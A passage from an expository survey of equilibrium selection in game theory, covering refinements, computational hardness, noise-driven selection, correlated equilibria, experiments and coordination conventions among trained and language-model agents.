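Brandl and Brandt also proved that rules that nearly satisfy their axioms accept only approximate Nash equilibria. This result does not show that such rules must accept all the equilibria, so the case against refinements depends on the axioms holding exactly. Brandl (2026) shows in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* that versions of these axioms no longer single out Nash equilibrium if agents can act on linked recommendations, as when both watch the same coin toss.

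In *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, Crescenzi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose the second hunter can only hunt hares. The first hunter's best action is then Hare, so Hare with Hare is the obvious solution. The same is true if only the first hunter is limited to hares. Under one of Crescenzi's axioms, a solution to two such restricted games must also be a solution to the game that combines their actions. Combining these two gives the full stag hunt, so Hare with Hare must be a solution to it. The same argument works for Stag with Stag and for every other equilibrium.

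In each restricted game, only one hunter has a choice, so the axiom lets us test a solution by changing one agent's action at a time, as the definition of Nash equilibrium does. Payoff dominance compares outcomes in which both hunters have changed their actions, which the axioms leave out. The theorem proves that adding this comparison would violate the axioms, but not that agents should ignore it. It also doesn't help an agent choose among the accepted equilibria.

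### Axioms that support refinements

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens started an opposing programme in 1986. They argued that refinements should follow from principles of individual decision-making, and they looked for equilibria that survive small disturbances. They assumed that every agent has a small chance of playing each of its actions by mistake. A stable solution has an equilibrium close to it however we distribute these mistakes. The solution may be a set of equilibria, because they showed that a single equilibrium cannot always meet their requirements.

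*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2025) continues this programme with three axioms. The first requires each solution to contain an equilibrium that remains sensible at every point in a sequential game, even after a mistake. The second and third require the solutions to stay the same when strategies or players that make no strategic difference are added. Govindan and Wilson proved that under these axioms every solution must contain a stable set, in the stricter sense that Mertens later developed. The result holds for sequential games in which agents remember what they have done and seen, except those with special coincidences among the payoffs.

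This theorem does not contradict Brandl and Brandt's, because the axioms differ. Brandl notes that Kohlberg and Mertens's principle about irrelevant strategies implies the axiom about duplicate actions. A refinement that keeps that principle and respects dominant actions must therefore give up the coin-toss axiom. The disagreement is about which principles matter more, which a proof cannot settle.

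Stability is also little help in the stag hunt. It can rule out equilibria that depend on fragile threats, but all three equilibria here withstand small mistakes. If hunters choose the wrong action by mistake 1 percent of the time, a hunter who expects Stag can still be 99 percent sure of it, well above the 7/8 needed, so Stag remains the best response. Hare remains the best response to Hare for the same reason. The equilibrium in which each hunter chooses Stag 7/8 of the time also remains, because it already uses both actions more often than small mistakes would require.

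Checking for stability is also difficult. Govindan and Wilson call it "a forbidding task", since it requires studying how the equilibria change across a whole family of disturbed games. They suggest approximations, such as repeatedly deleting dominated strategies or testing only the disturbances that matter in a particular application. Two designers who choose different approximations may reach different equilibria.

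### The cost of finding the chosen equilibrium

Even if all designers agreed on a rule, their agents would still have to compute which equilibrium it selects. In the stag hunt this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but in large games it can be much harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved this for rules that favour high payoffs. They showed how to turn any logical formula with n variables into a symmetric game for two agents. Each agent can quit or name a literal, such as "x₃ is true". If both quit, each gets 0. If both name literals, each gets −2 if the literals contradict each other and 1 otherwise. If only one quits, it gets 1 and the other gets −2.

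The agents can also name a variable or a clause (one of the conditions that make up the formula). Against a partner that names only literals, doing so pays 2 − np, where p is the probability that the partner's literal belongs to that variable or clause. If the partner's literals leave some clause unsatisfied, naming that clause pays 2, more than the 1 available from naming literals. So the agents can sustain a payoff of 1 only by naming, with equal probability, the n literals of an assignment that makes the whole formula true.

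It is always an equilibrium for both agents to quit. A better equilibrium exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that yields a total payoff above a given level, that gives every agent a given amount, or that no other outcome improves on for everybody. Even deciding whether there is more than one equilibrium is NP-hard. Counting equilibria is hard too, because these games have one more equilibrium than the formula has satisfying assignments.

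Tracing is hard for a different reason. Goldberg and colleagues compare it to following a line through an enormous graph made up of separate paths. A computer can quickly find the neighbours of any point and is given the start of one path. Finding the end of any one path, no matter which, is the standard problem in a class called PPAD, and finding an arbitrary Nash equilibrium is exactly as hard. The tracing procedure must find the end of the particular path that begins at the prior, and there is no known quick way to check that a proposed endpoint lies on that path.

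Goldberg and colleagues proved that tracing is PSPACE-complete, even with two agents, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Their main proof uses a fixed starting game in which each agent's first action has a payoff of 1 and its other actions have a payoff of 0. They extended the proof to three related algorithms that start from a uniform prior. The path can also double back an exponential number of times, so t may not rise steadily from 0 to 1. These are worst-case results, and many practical games will be easier.

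An agent might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each of two agents has n actions, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds one in about n^(log n/ε²) steps. Some approximate equilibrium always uses only about (log n)/ε² actions per agent, so the algorithm can search through all combinations of that size. The algorithm is faster than exponential time, but still too slow for large games.

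Several proofs that nobody can do much better relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is now the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps. Fortnow points out that the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

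The refutation matters most for rules that choose among approximate equilibria. In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) assumed the hypothesis to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes about n^(log n) steps, for ε up to almost 1/8. They derived similar bounds for finding equilibria with other properties, such as a minimum payoff for both agents. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein also assumed the hypothesis in an earlier bound on total payoff.

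Other bounds are less affected. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that, under a version of the hypothesis for PPAD, finding any approximate equilibrium takes nearly n^(log n) steps when ε is small enough. The new 3-SAT algorithm saves only factors of log n in the exponent, and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual form of the PPAD hypothesis already allows for savings of that size. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) also derives a bound of this general kind from a weaker assumption.

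*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) includes a bound on finding approximate equilibria that is still supported, because it assumes conjectures about PPAD and not the refuted hypothesis. The paper's bound on a related class of cooperative games did assume that hypothesis, so it has lost that support.

For very small ε, Rubinstein's bound also covers equilibria with a high total payoff, because finding one also finds an approximate equilibrium. For larger ε, a weaker form of the bound by Deligkas and colleagues may still hold. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the failed hypothesis with one from 1990, which the new algorithm does not contradict. They show that many old bounds then hold with slightly smaller exponents, and their method covers the general type of proof that Deligkas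 and colleagues used.

The NP-hardness and PSPACE-completeness results still hold because they do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Approximation also poses a practical problem in large games, since two agents may agree on a rule but arrive at different equilibria because they use different shortcuts to apply it.

### Improving outcomes without choosing an equilibrium

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, avoid choosing an equilibrium. They consider people who each send a representative, such as a software agent, to play a game for them. Even if these people cannot agree on an equilibrium or predict what their representatives will do, they can look for new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off as the original game would have, however the representatives would have played it. Such a change is called a safe Pareto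 improvement.

Suppose two owners send agents to negotiate, with these payoffs.

| | Other insists | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and a different agent insists in each. If both insist, they fight and each owner loses 10. Now suppose the owners discover a way to fight that reduces each owner's loss to 1.

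Simply telling the agents that they would lose less in a fight could make things worse. When each agent loses 10 in a fight, an agent insists only if it thinks the chance of the other insisting is below 2/13, or about 15 percent. When each loses 1, this threshold rises to 50 percent. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each would then insist half the time instead of 2/13 of the time, and the average payoff would fall from about 1.85 to 1.5.

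The owners can instead tell their agents to use the cheaper fight but to choose their actions as if it still cost 10. The agents then face the same decision as before, so they have no reason to behave differently. Nothing changes if they would have avoided a fight, and each owner loses 1 instead of 10 if they would have fought. In the equilibrium where both randomise, the average payoff rises to about 2.06, but the owners do not need to know whether their agents play that equilibrium, another one or none.

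The guarantee depends on how the agents reason. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents never choose an action if another would be better no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Under assumptions like these, finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete in general.

The owners must also be able to trust each other's instructions. If one owner secretly tells its agent the true loss from a fight, that agent becomes more willing to insist, while the other agent still acts as if a fight would mean a loss of 10. A milder selection problem can also return if one kind of low-damage fight favours the first owner and another favours the second. The owners then have to agree on which to use, although if they fail they are no worse off than when they started.

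## Equilibria chosen by noise, learning and convention

Agents can reach the same equilibrium without first agreeing on a rule for choosing one. They may reason their way to it from slightly uncertain information, drift to it through repeated play, or learn it in training. The equilibrium they reach depends on the details of the process, sometimes including ones that seem too small to matter.

### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

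Payoff dominance and risk dominance both assume that the agents know the payoffs exactly. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, instead gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. They proved that in two-agent, two-action games, as the errors become very small, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

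In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) explain the argument with an example in which two agents each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other agent also invests and θ − 1 if it does not, while staying out pays 0. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, as in the stag hunt. The stag hunt is this game with θ = 1/8, apart from the units. Stag pays 1 more than Hare if the partner chooses Stag and 7 less if it does not, and dividing these differences by 8 gives θ = 1/8 and θ − 1 = −7/8.

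Now suppose each agent sees only a private signal, which is θ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that beforehand every value of θ seemed equally likely. An agent with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing even if the other invests, so it stays out. An agent with a signal of 0.1 knows this and gives a 24 percent chance to the other's signal being below 0. Its expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.1 − 0.24, which is negative, so it stays out too. The same reasoning covers every signal below about 0.15. An agent with a signal of 0.2 then knows that the other stays out below 0.15, and the limit moves up to about 0.25, then to 0.31, and eventually to 1/2. A matching argument starts from agents with signals above 1, who are sure to invest, and works down to 1/2.

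The limit is 1/2 because an agent at the cutoff thinks its partner is equally likely to be above or below it, so it expects θ − 1/2 from investing. The stag hunt's 1/8 is well below this, so both hunters choose Hare. With more accurate signals, the argument takes more rounds but reaches the same conclusion.

With many agents, an agent at the cutoff treats every proportion of others investing, from none to all, as equally likely. Morris and Shin point out that an agent can therefore skip the long chain of reasoning and best-respond directly to that belief.

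Besides noise, the argument requires that the agents have common knowledge of how the errors arise and think it possible that θ is extreme enough to make one action best whatever the partner does. Two programs that read their payoffs from the same file have no private errors, so both equilibria remain. Two robots that estimate the payoffs with their own sensors are closer to Carlsson and van Damme's model. Morris and Shin note that in games with more actions, the outcome can depend on the form of the noise.

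### Mistakes in a large population

In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published a different argument for selection. Their agents do very little reasoning. Each best-responds to what others have done recently, but occasionally makes a mistake. A population that reaches a pure-strategy equilibrium of the stag hunt would stay there permanently if no one made mistakes. Mistakes can move it from any state to any other, so we can ask where it spends most of its time.

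In a population of 80 hunters, each hunter chooses one action per round and uses it with everyone else. A hunter prefers Stag only if more than 7/8 of the others choose it. If everyone is hunting stags, about 10 simultaneous mistakes make Hare the best response, and the rest of the population switches to it. If everyone is hunting hares, it takes about 70 simultaneous mistakes to make Stag the best response.

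When each hunter errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance of the first accident shrinks like ε¹⁰ and the chance of the second like ε⁷⁰, so the population spends almost all its time at Hare as ε approaches zero. An equilibrium that keeps a positive share of the time in this limit is called stochastically stable. In symmetric games with two actions, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

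This result depends on mistakes being about equally common in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that if mistakes are experiments, agents should experiment less when things are going well. In their example, two agents get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they differ, the first action pays 0 and the second pays 4. With equal mistake rates, a large population settles on the second action. But if the rate is ε near the second equilibrium and εᵃ near the first, where nobody could earn more, the population settles on the first action for any a above 3/2. If ε is 1 percent, the rate near the first equilibrium must be below 0.1 percent.

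A good outcome for the 80 hunters is harder to get, because a would have to exceed about 7. But Bergin and Lipman prove that, for any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes, some set of small mistake rates brings the process with mistakes as close to that outcome as we like. A prediction of this kind therefore needs a theory of why agents make mistakes.

### How long the shift takes

A result about the very long run may be of little use for predicting the near future. If the 80 hunters start at Stag and each errs 5 percent of the time, 10 or more err in the same round about once in 150 rounds. At a 1 percent error rate, this happens about once in 115 million rounds. The return from Hare to Stag takes more than 10⁷⁹ rounds even at the 5 percent rate.

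*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) reports a common criticism of stochastic stability: when mistakes are rare enough, the time to escape the wrong equilibrium grows exponentially with the population. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young, 2016) finds that this exponential growth can occur in a much wider class of games. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concludes that history largely determines behavior in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. An agent that joins such a population should usually expect the existing custom to continue, even if a different equilibrium is stochastically stable.

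A population can move from Stag to Hare faster when agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters form a ring and each responds only to the two beside it. If two adjacent hunters switch to Hare by mistake, only half of each one's neighbours still hunt stag, well short of the 7/8 needed for Stag, so both stay with Hare. The hunters on either side of them now face the same split and switch too, and Hare spreads around the ring. A larger population has more places for this to start, so the wait for the first such pair of mistakes does not grow with population size.

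Kreindler and Young show that selection can also be fast without neighbours, if agents use the logit response with a moderate amount of noise. In a very large population of hunters who all revise at once, if a share x chose Stag in the last round, the share in the next round is

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(8x − 7))).

If everyone starts by choosing Stag and λ = 1, the share choosing Stag falls to 73 percent, then 24 percent, then under 1 percent. With λ = 5, it settles at about 99 percent. The outcome changes at a λ of about 4.6, where a hunter surrounded by stag hunters errs about 1 percent of the time. Below that λ, errors lead to more errors, because each hunter who abandons Stag reduces how much the others would lose by doing the same.

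In the games that Kreindler and Young study, once noise passes a critical level, the waiting time stays bounded no matter how large the population is. An initial error rate of about 12 percent is enough, whatever the size of the payoff advantage. At an error rate of about 5 percent, agents typically need 20 to 50 revisions each to reach the new equilibrium. So this kind of selection is useful for prediction when agents are fairly noisy or meet only a few others, and much less useful for large groups of careful agents.

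### From pure noise to full rationality

In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent responds noisily to the others' behaviour and correctly anticipates that behaviour, including its noise. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the idea to explain behaviour in experiments, but it can also be used to select an equilibrium. When λ, the precision of the agents' responses, is 0, everyone chooses at random, so there is only one such equilibrium. As λ rises, we can follow that equilibrium along a continuous path, which in almost every game leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

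In the stag hunt, a quantal response equilibrium is a share x that the formula above leaves unchanged. The path starts at 1/2, and the probability of Stag falls to 0.41 at λ = 0.1, 0.15 at λ = 0.3 and 0.03 at λ = 0.5, then continues towards zero. Quantal response equilibria near Stag appear only when λ reaches about 4.6, and by then the path is close to Hare. The procedure therefore selects Hare, much as the tracing procedure does when it starts from an even prior.

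Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that the path need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents get nothing unless their actions match. Matching on A pays each of them 4, and matching on B pays the first 1 and the second 15. A is risk-dominant because the product of the two agents' payoffs is 16 for A and 15 for B. But the second agent gains so much more from B that it starts to favor B while the first is still choosing almost at random. By λ = 0.25, the second agent chooses A only about 20 percent of the time, which makes the first agent indifferent between the two actions. As λ rises further, the first agent also comes to favor B, and the path ends at the equilibrium where both choose B.

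Dividing the second agent's payoffs by four changes neither its best responses nor the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the path now ends at A. A designer who selects equilibria this way must therefore decide how to compare the two agents' payoffs, which have no natural common unit. The choice of the logit formula may matter less. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) find in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* that, under certain conditions on the payoffs of a two-by-two game, a wide range of noise models select the same equilibrium, as long as the noise treats both agents and all actions alike.

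### Noise as a designer's tool

A designer who controls the agents' payoffs can choose them so that a noisy process settles on the desired outcome. The usual method is log-linear learning, in which agents update one at a time, each making a logit response to the others' current actions.

Log-linear learning is easiest to analyse in a potential game. In such a game, whenever one agent changes its action, a single function Φ of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. The long-run share of time the agents spend at a joint action a is then proportional to exp(λΦ(a)), so with a large λ they spend nearly all their time where Φ is highest.

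The stag hunt is a potential game. We can set the potential Φ to 0 when both hunters choose Hare. If one hunter switches to Stag, that hunter loses 7, so Φ is −7 when the actions differ. If the other hunter then switches, the second hunter gains 1, so Φ is −6 when both choose Stag. The equilibrium where both choose Hare has the higher potential, so it is selected.

Now suppose the designer pays s to a hunter who hunts the stag alone and would otherwise get 0. The potential when both choose Stag becomes s − 6, so any payment above 6 makes Stag the selected equilibrium. Hare with Hare is still an equilibrium if s is below 7, but with s = 6.5 and λ = 10, both hunters choose Stag more than 99 percent of the time. They choose different actions only about once in 11,000 rounds, so the designer rarely has to pay. If both start at Hare, they need around 300 revisions to leave that equilibrium.

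Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez (2022), in *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems*, use a simpler learning rule, in which agents try actions and adopt the one that gave the highest payoff. They prove that adding some noise to this rule can produce efficient results quickly when a problem has a single best solution.

Robots can also use a potential without any noise. In *Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021), each robot wants to reach its goal efficiently and avoid collisions. If any two robots assign the same cost to getting close to each other, their game has a potential: the sum of the individual costs, plus each pair's collision cost counted once. A planner can then minimise this function as if it controlled a single robot, and the result is an equilibrium. Kavuncu and colleagues tested the method on two quadcopters that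 swapped places by changing altitude. The game may have other equilibria that the planner doesn't search for. This does no harm when every robot runs the same planner, but a human pilot may follow a different equilibrium, for example by dodging the other way.

### Shared signals

A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, extends the idea of the shared coin toss in Bach or Stravinsky. A device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution π and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying. For every agent i, every action aᵢ the device may recommend and every alternative aᵢ′,

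Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ.

A traffic light is the standard example. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing with these payoffs.

| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Wait** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green, each driver's average payoff is 4.5. The driver with a red light expects the other to go, and so gets 2 by waiting and 0 by going. The driver with a green light gets 7 by going and 6 by waiting.

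A device that signals each driver privately can do better. Suppose it chooses with equal probability between sending only the first driver, sending only the second and telling both to wait. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to go or wait. Waiting then pays 4 on average and going pays 3.5, so the driver obeys. A driver told to go knows that the other is waiting, so obeys too. Each driver gets 5 on average, more than with the light and more than the 4.67 from the equilibrium where both randomise independently.

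Because the conditions are linear in π, a computer can quickly find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, a problem that is NP-hard for Nash equilibria. But correlated equilibria include all the Nash equilibria and usually many more, so whoever designs the signal has to choose among them.

### What people do

People often coordinate using features of a situation that aren't reflected in the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling called the solutions they reach this way focal points. In an experiment that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran in 1990, people asked to name any year often gave their year of birth. When the experimenters promised money for matching an unknown partner's answer, most chose 1990.

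Labels help less when the better equilibrium is also the riskier one. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, which pays each person $1.30 if the number is 7 and $0.70 if it is 1.

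In the first round, 31 percent of the 107 subjects chose 7 and 2 percent chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose 1. But 12 of the 14 pairs that stayed together reached the best equilibrium.

The arithmetic helps explain the difference. If the others choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worth the risk only when there is at least an even chance that they all choose 7. With one partner, being 50 percent sure is enough. With 14 others, being 95 percent sure of each gives only a 49 percent chance that all choose 7. People who keep the same partner can also risk choosing a high number for a round or two to show what they intend.

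In two-action stag hunts, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts behaviour reliably. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier experiments with a new one. People chose Stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. A better predictor was the range of beliefs about the other player's choice that make Stag a best response. People chose Stag more often as this range grew.

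People may not play an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half the subjects chose the strategy belonging to such an equilibrium. An agent that expects to interact with people should therefore treat both criteria as evidence of what they will do, but give more weight to records of how people have played similar games.

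### Conventions in trained agents

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, works well in two-player zero-sum games, but in cooperative games it tends to produce private conventions. Whatever the copies happen to try early on becomes a habit as they adapt to one another, and the score does not depend on whether an outsider could guess that habit.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play usually learn to pull one of the nine. Two agents from the same run then score 1, but agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine.

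Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner on first meeting. Other-play trains agents to do this using the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself whose labels are scrambled by a random symmetry φ. It looks for a strategy π that maximises the score of π paired with φ(π), averaged over all φ. Choosing one of the nine equal levers now succeeds only one time in nine, because the partner's version of that lever could be any of them. Every symmetry leaves the tenth lever unchanged, so the agent learns to pull it and scores 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

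The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so a habit such as using a hint about red to mean "discard your oldest card" is arbitrary. In results from 2020, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 with their training partners and about 2.5 with agents from other runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to about 15, and to about 22 when the agents also learned to predict their own cards.

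Other-play requires a designer who knows the symmetries, and it discards labels that people find useful. For example, an agent that treated all years alike would have no reason to pick the current one when asked to name a year. Symmetry can also leave more than one answer, so separate runs of other-play can still learn incompatible strategies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed this and proposed an additional rule for breaking ties.

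More recent work suggests that arbitrary conventions are only part of the problem. Gessler, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, studied Overcooked, a cooking game that many researchers had used to test zero-shot coordination. When they trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, agents from separate runs worked together successfully. The earlier failures therefore came largely from situations the agents had not seen in training. The new version of the game gives the players different information, so that they need conventions.

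Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agents trained with only one partner but in a vast number of automatically generated kitchens. They then cooperated well with new partners, including people. A habit that depends on one kitchen's layout is of little use in another, so varied tasks favour more general ways of cooperating. Varied tasks may not help with signals whose meaning is purely conventional, as in Hanabi. For that game, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides simulated human players trained on a large collection of human games, so researchers can test agents against human conventions without recruiting people each time.

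### Conventions among language models

Language models learn many human conventions in training, but groups of them also form new ones. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran groups of 24 to 200 agents built on Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. In each round, two randomly drawn agents each chose a name from a shared list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Although each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, whole groups settled on a single name.

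Some names won more often than chance would suggest, even when agents with no history showed no preference between them. The bias came from how agents reacted to early matches and mismatches, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it. A large enough minority of agents that always used another name could overturn an established convention, though the size needed varied widely between models. This resembles the tipping of the 80 hunters, except that here someone could arrange the "mistakes" on purpose.

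A designer who controls all the models can try to leave only one convention for working together. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that teams of language models often fail to beat a single strong model because nothing specifies which convention to use. One agent may divide up the task while another expects a debate. The team can also switch back and forth between conventions or drift between them during training. If a team has a fixed probability of landing on a worse convention each round, its total loss relative to the better one grows in proportion to time, even if it is at an equilibrium in every round.

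Their remedy is to reward each agent for keeping some randomness in its choices, which turns best responses into logit responses. A temperature, the counterpart of 1/λ, scales this reward and can differ between agents and situations. If the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's incentives, there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium. Under further technical conditions, a standard learning procedure approaches it at a steady rate.

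One version of the method adjusts the prompts of fixed models, and the other fine-tunes the models. Across reasoning and planning tests, they beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively. Xie and colleagues say the uniqueness condition may be stricter than necessary for large language models and treat it mainly as a design principle, so these gains don't show that the models had only one equilibrium.

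A unique equilibrium is also not necessarily a good one. In the stag hunt, a temperature above about 0.22 leaves only one quantal response equilibrium, the one near Hare. The designer also cannot skip the condition just because the agents share a goal. In the matching game, the agents' interests are identical, but each one's best action still depends entirely on the other's, even though Xie and colleagues describe agents with no such mutual influence as fully cooperative.

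### Inferring which equilibrium a partner is playing

A robot that works beside a person can watch what the person does, but it can't choose their training or add a bonus to their payoffs. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm and a person share a table, and each has to move an object. Often there is one equilibrium in which the robot reaches first and the person waits, and another in which the person goes first. If each expects the other to wait, they collide.

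The robot samples movements for itself and the person, including staying still, and estimates how long each combination would take. It gives any collision an infinite penalty. It then finds the equilibria, discards any that are worse for both than another equilibrium, and gives each of the rest a probability proportional to the product of two terms. The first comes from a social norm of letting whoever has the quickest clear path go first. The second comes from how closely the person's movements so far fit each equilibrium, which the robot uses to judge whether the person tends to push ahead or hold back. The robot follows the most probable equilibrium for a short time and then plans again.

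Suppose the norm gives a probability of 0.27 to the robot going first and 0.73 to the person going first. If the person has been holding back, so that their movements give the same two outcomes 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.243 and 0.073. Normalizing these gives the robot going first a probability of about 77 percent, so the robot reaches for its object despite the norm.

Bansal and colleagues tested this on a simulated person who could be defensive, selfish or norm-following. The robot collided less than half as often as it did with the best alternative, and it finished sooner. In a study with real people, it performed about as well as two people working together.

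This approach treats equilibrium selection as a forecasting problem, which suits an agent that cannot control its partner. But the forecast covers only equilibria. If a person hesitates, misjudges a distance or has no settled plan, the robot will still match their movements to the nearest equilibrium on its list.

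## What equilibrium leaves unsaid after a deviation

A robot that knows every equilibrium of its game still has to act when a person does something that fits none of them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this problem incompleteness, but it combines two separate gaps. First, Nash equilibrium puts almost no restriction on what an agent does in situations that never arise on the equilibrium path. Second, even a strategy with a sensible action for every situation can be a poor reply to agents who are not playing their part of the equilibrium. Game theorists' refinements of Nash equilibrium narrow the first gap but do little about the second, which appears even in games with a single move.

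### Empty threats

Suppose an entrant is deciding whether to enter a market that an incumbent controls. If it stays out, the entrant gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives each of them 1, or fight a price war, which gives each of them −1.

In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Neither can gain by deviating from the second equilibrium, since entering would lower the entrant's payoff from 0 to −1, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans as long as the entrant stays out. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating, so the threat isn't credible. Even an uncertain threat can support this outcome. If the incumbent would fight with probability f, the entrant's expected payoff from entering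 is 1 − 2f, so it can't gain by entering when f is at least 1/2.

A designer could easily overlook this fault in a program. If the incumbent program trains and plays only against entrants from the same equilibrium, nobody ever enters and it scores 2 every time. The fault costs something only when the program meets an entrant that comes in anyway. (If the incumbent could bind itself to fight before the entrant chose, the threat would be real, but that is a different game, with an extra move at the start.)

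Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out such threats. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point where the agents know everything that has happened so far. After entry, only the incumbent's choice remains, so the incumbent must accommodate, and the entrant enters. In a game without hidden information, we can find such equilibria by backward induction, solving the last choice first and working back to the start.

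Subgame perfection can still leave several equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is a credible punishment because it is itself an equilibrium of the rest of the game, so equilibria that rely on this threat survive. The stag hunt has no later situations to check, so all three of its equilibria remain.

Selten's other refinement, trembling-hand perfection, assumes that agents occasionally choose the wrong action. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each agent's strategy is still a best response when the others make some pattern of very rare mistakes. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent then expects 2(1 − ε) + ε if it plans to accommodate and 2(1 − ε) − ε if it plans to fight. Accommodating is better by 2ε, which is positive however rare the mistake, so the equilibrium in which the incumbent plans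 to fight is not trembling-hand perfect.

### Beliefs after a surprise

Subgame perfection rules out less when agents can't see everything. Suppose the entrant can enter with either of two products, both with the same payoffs as before, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the product. After entry, there is no point at which both agents know what has happened, so there is no smaller subgame to check. Subgame perfection therefore no longer rules out the incumbent's empty threat, even though the choice of product doesn't affect either agent's payoff.

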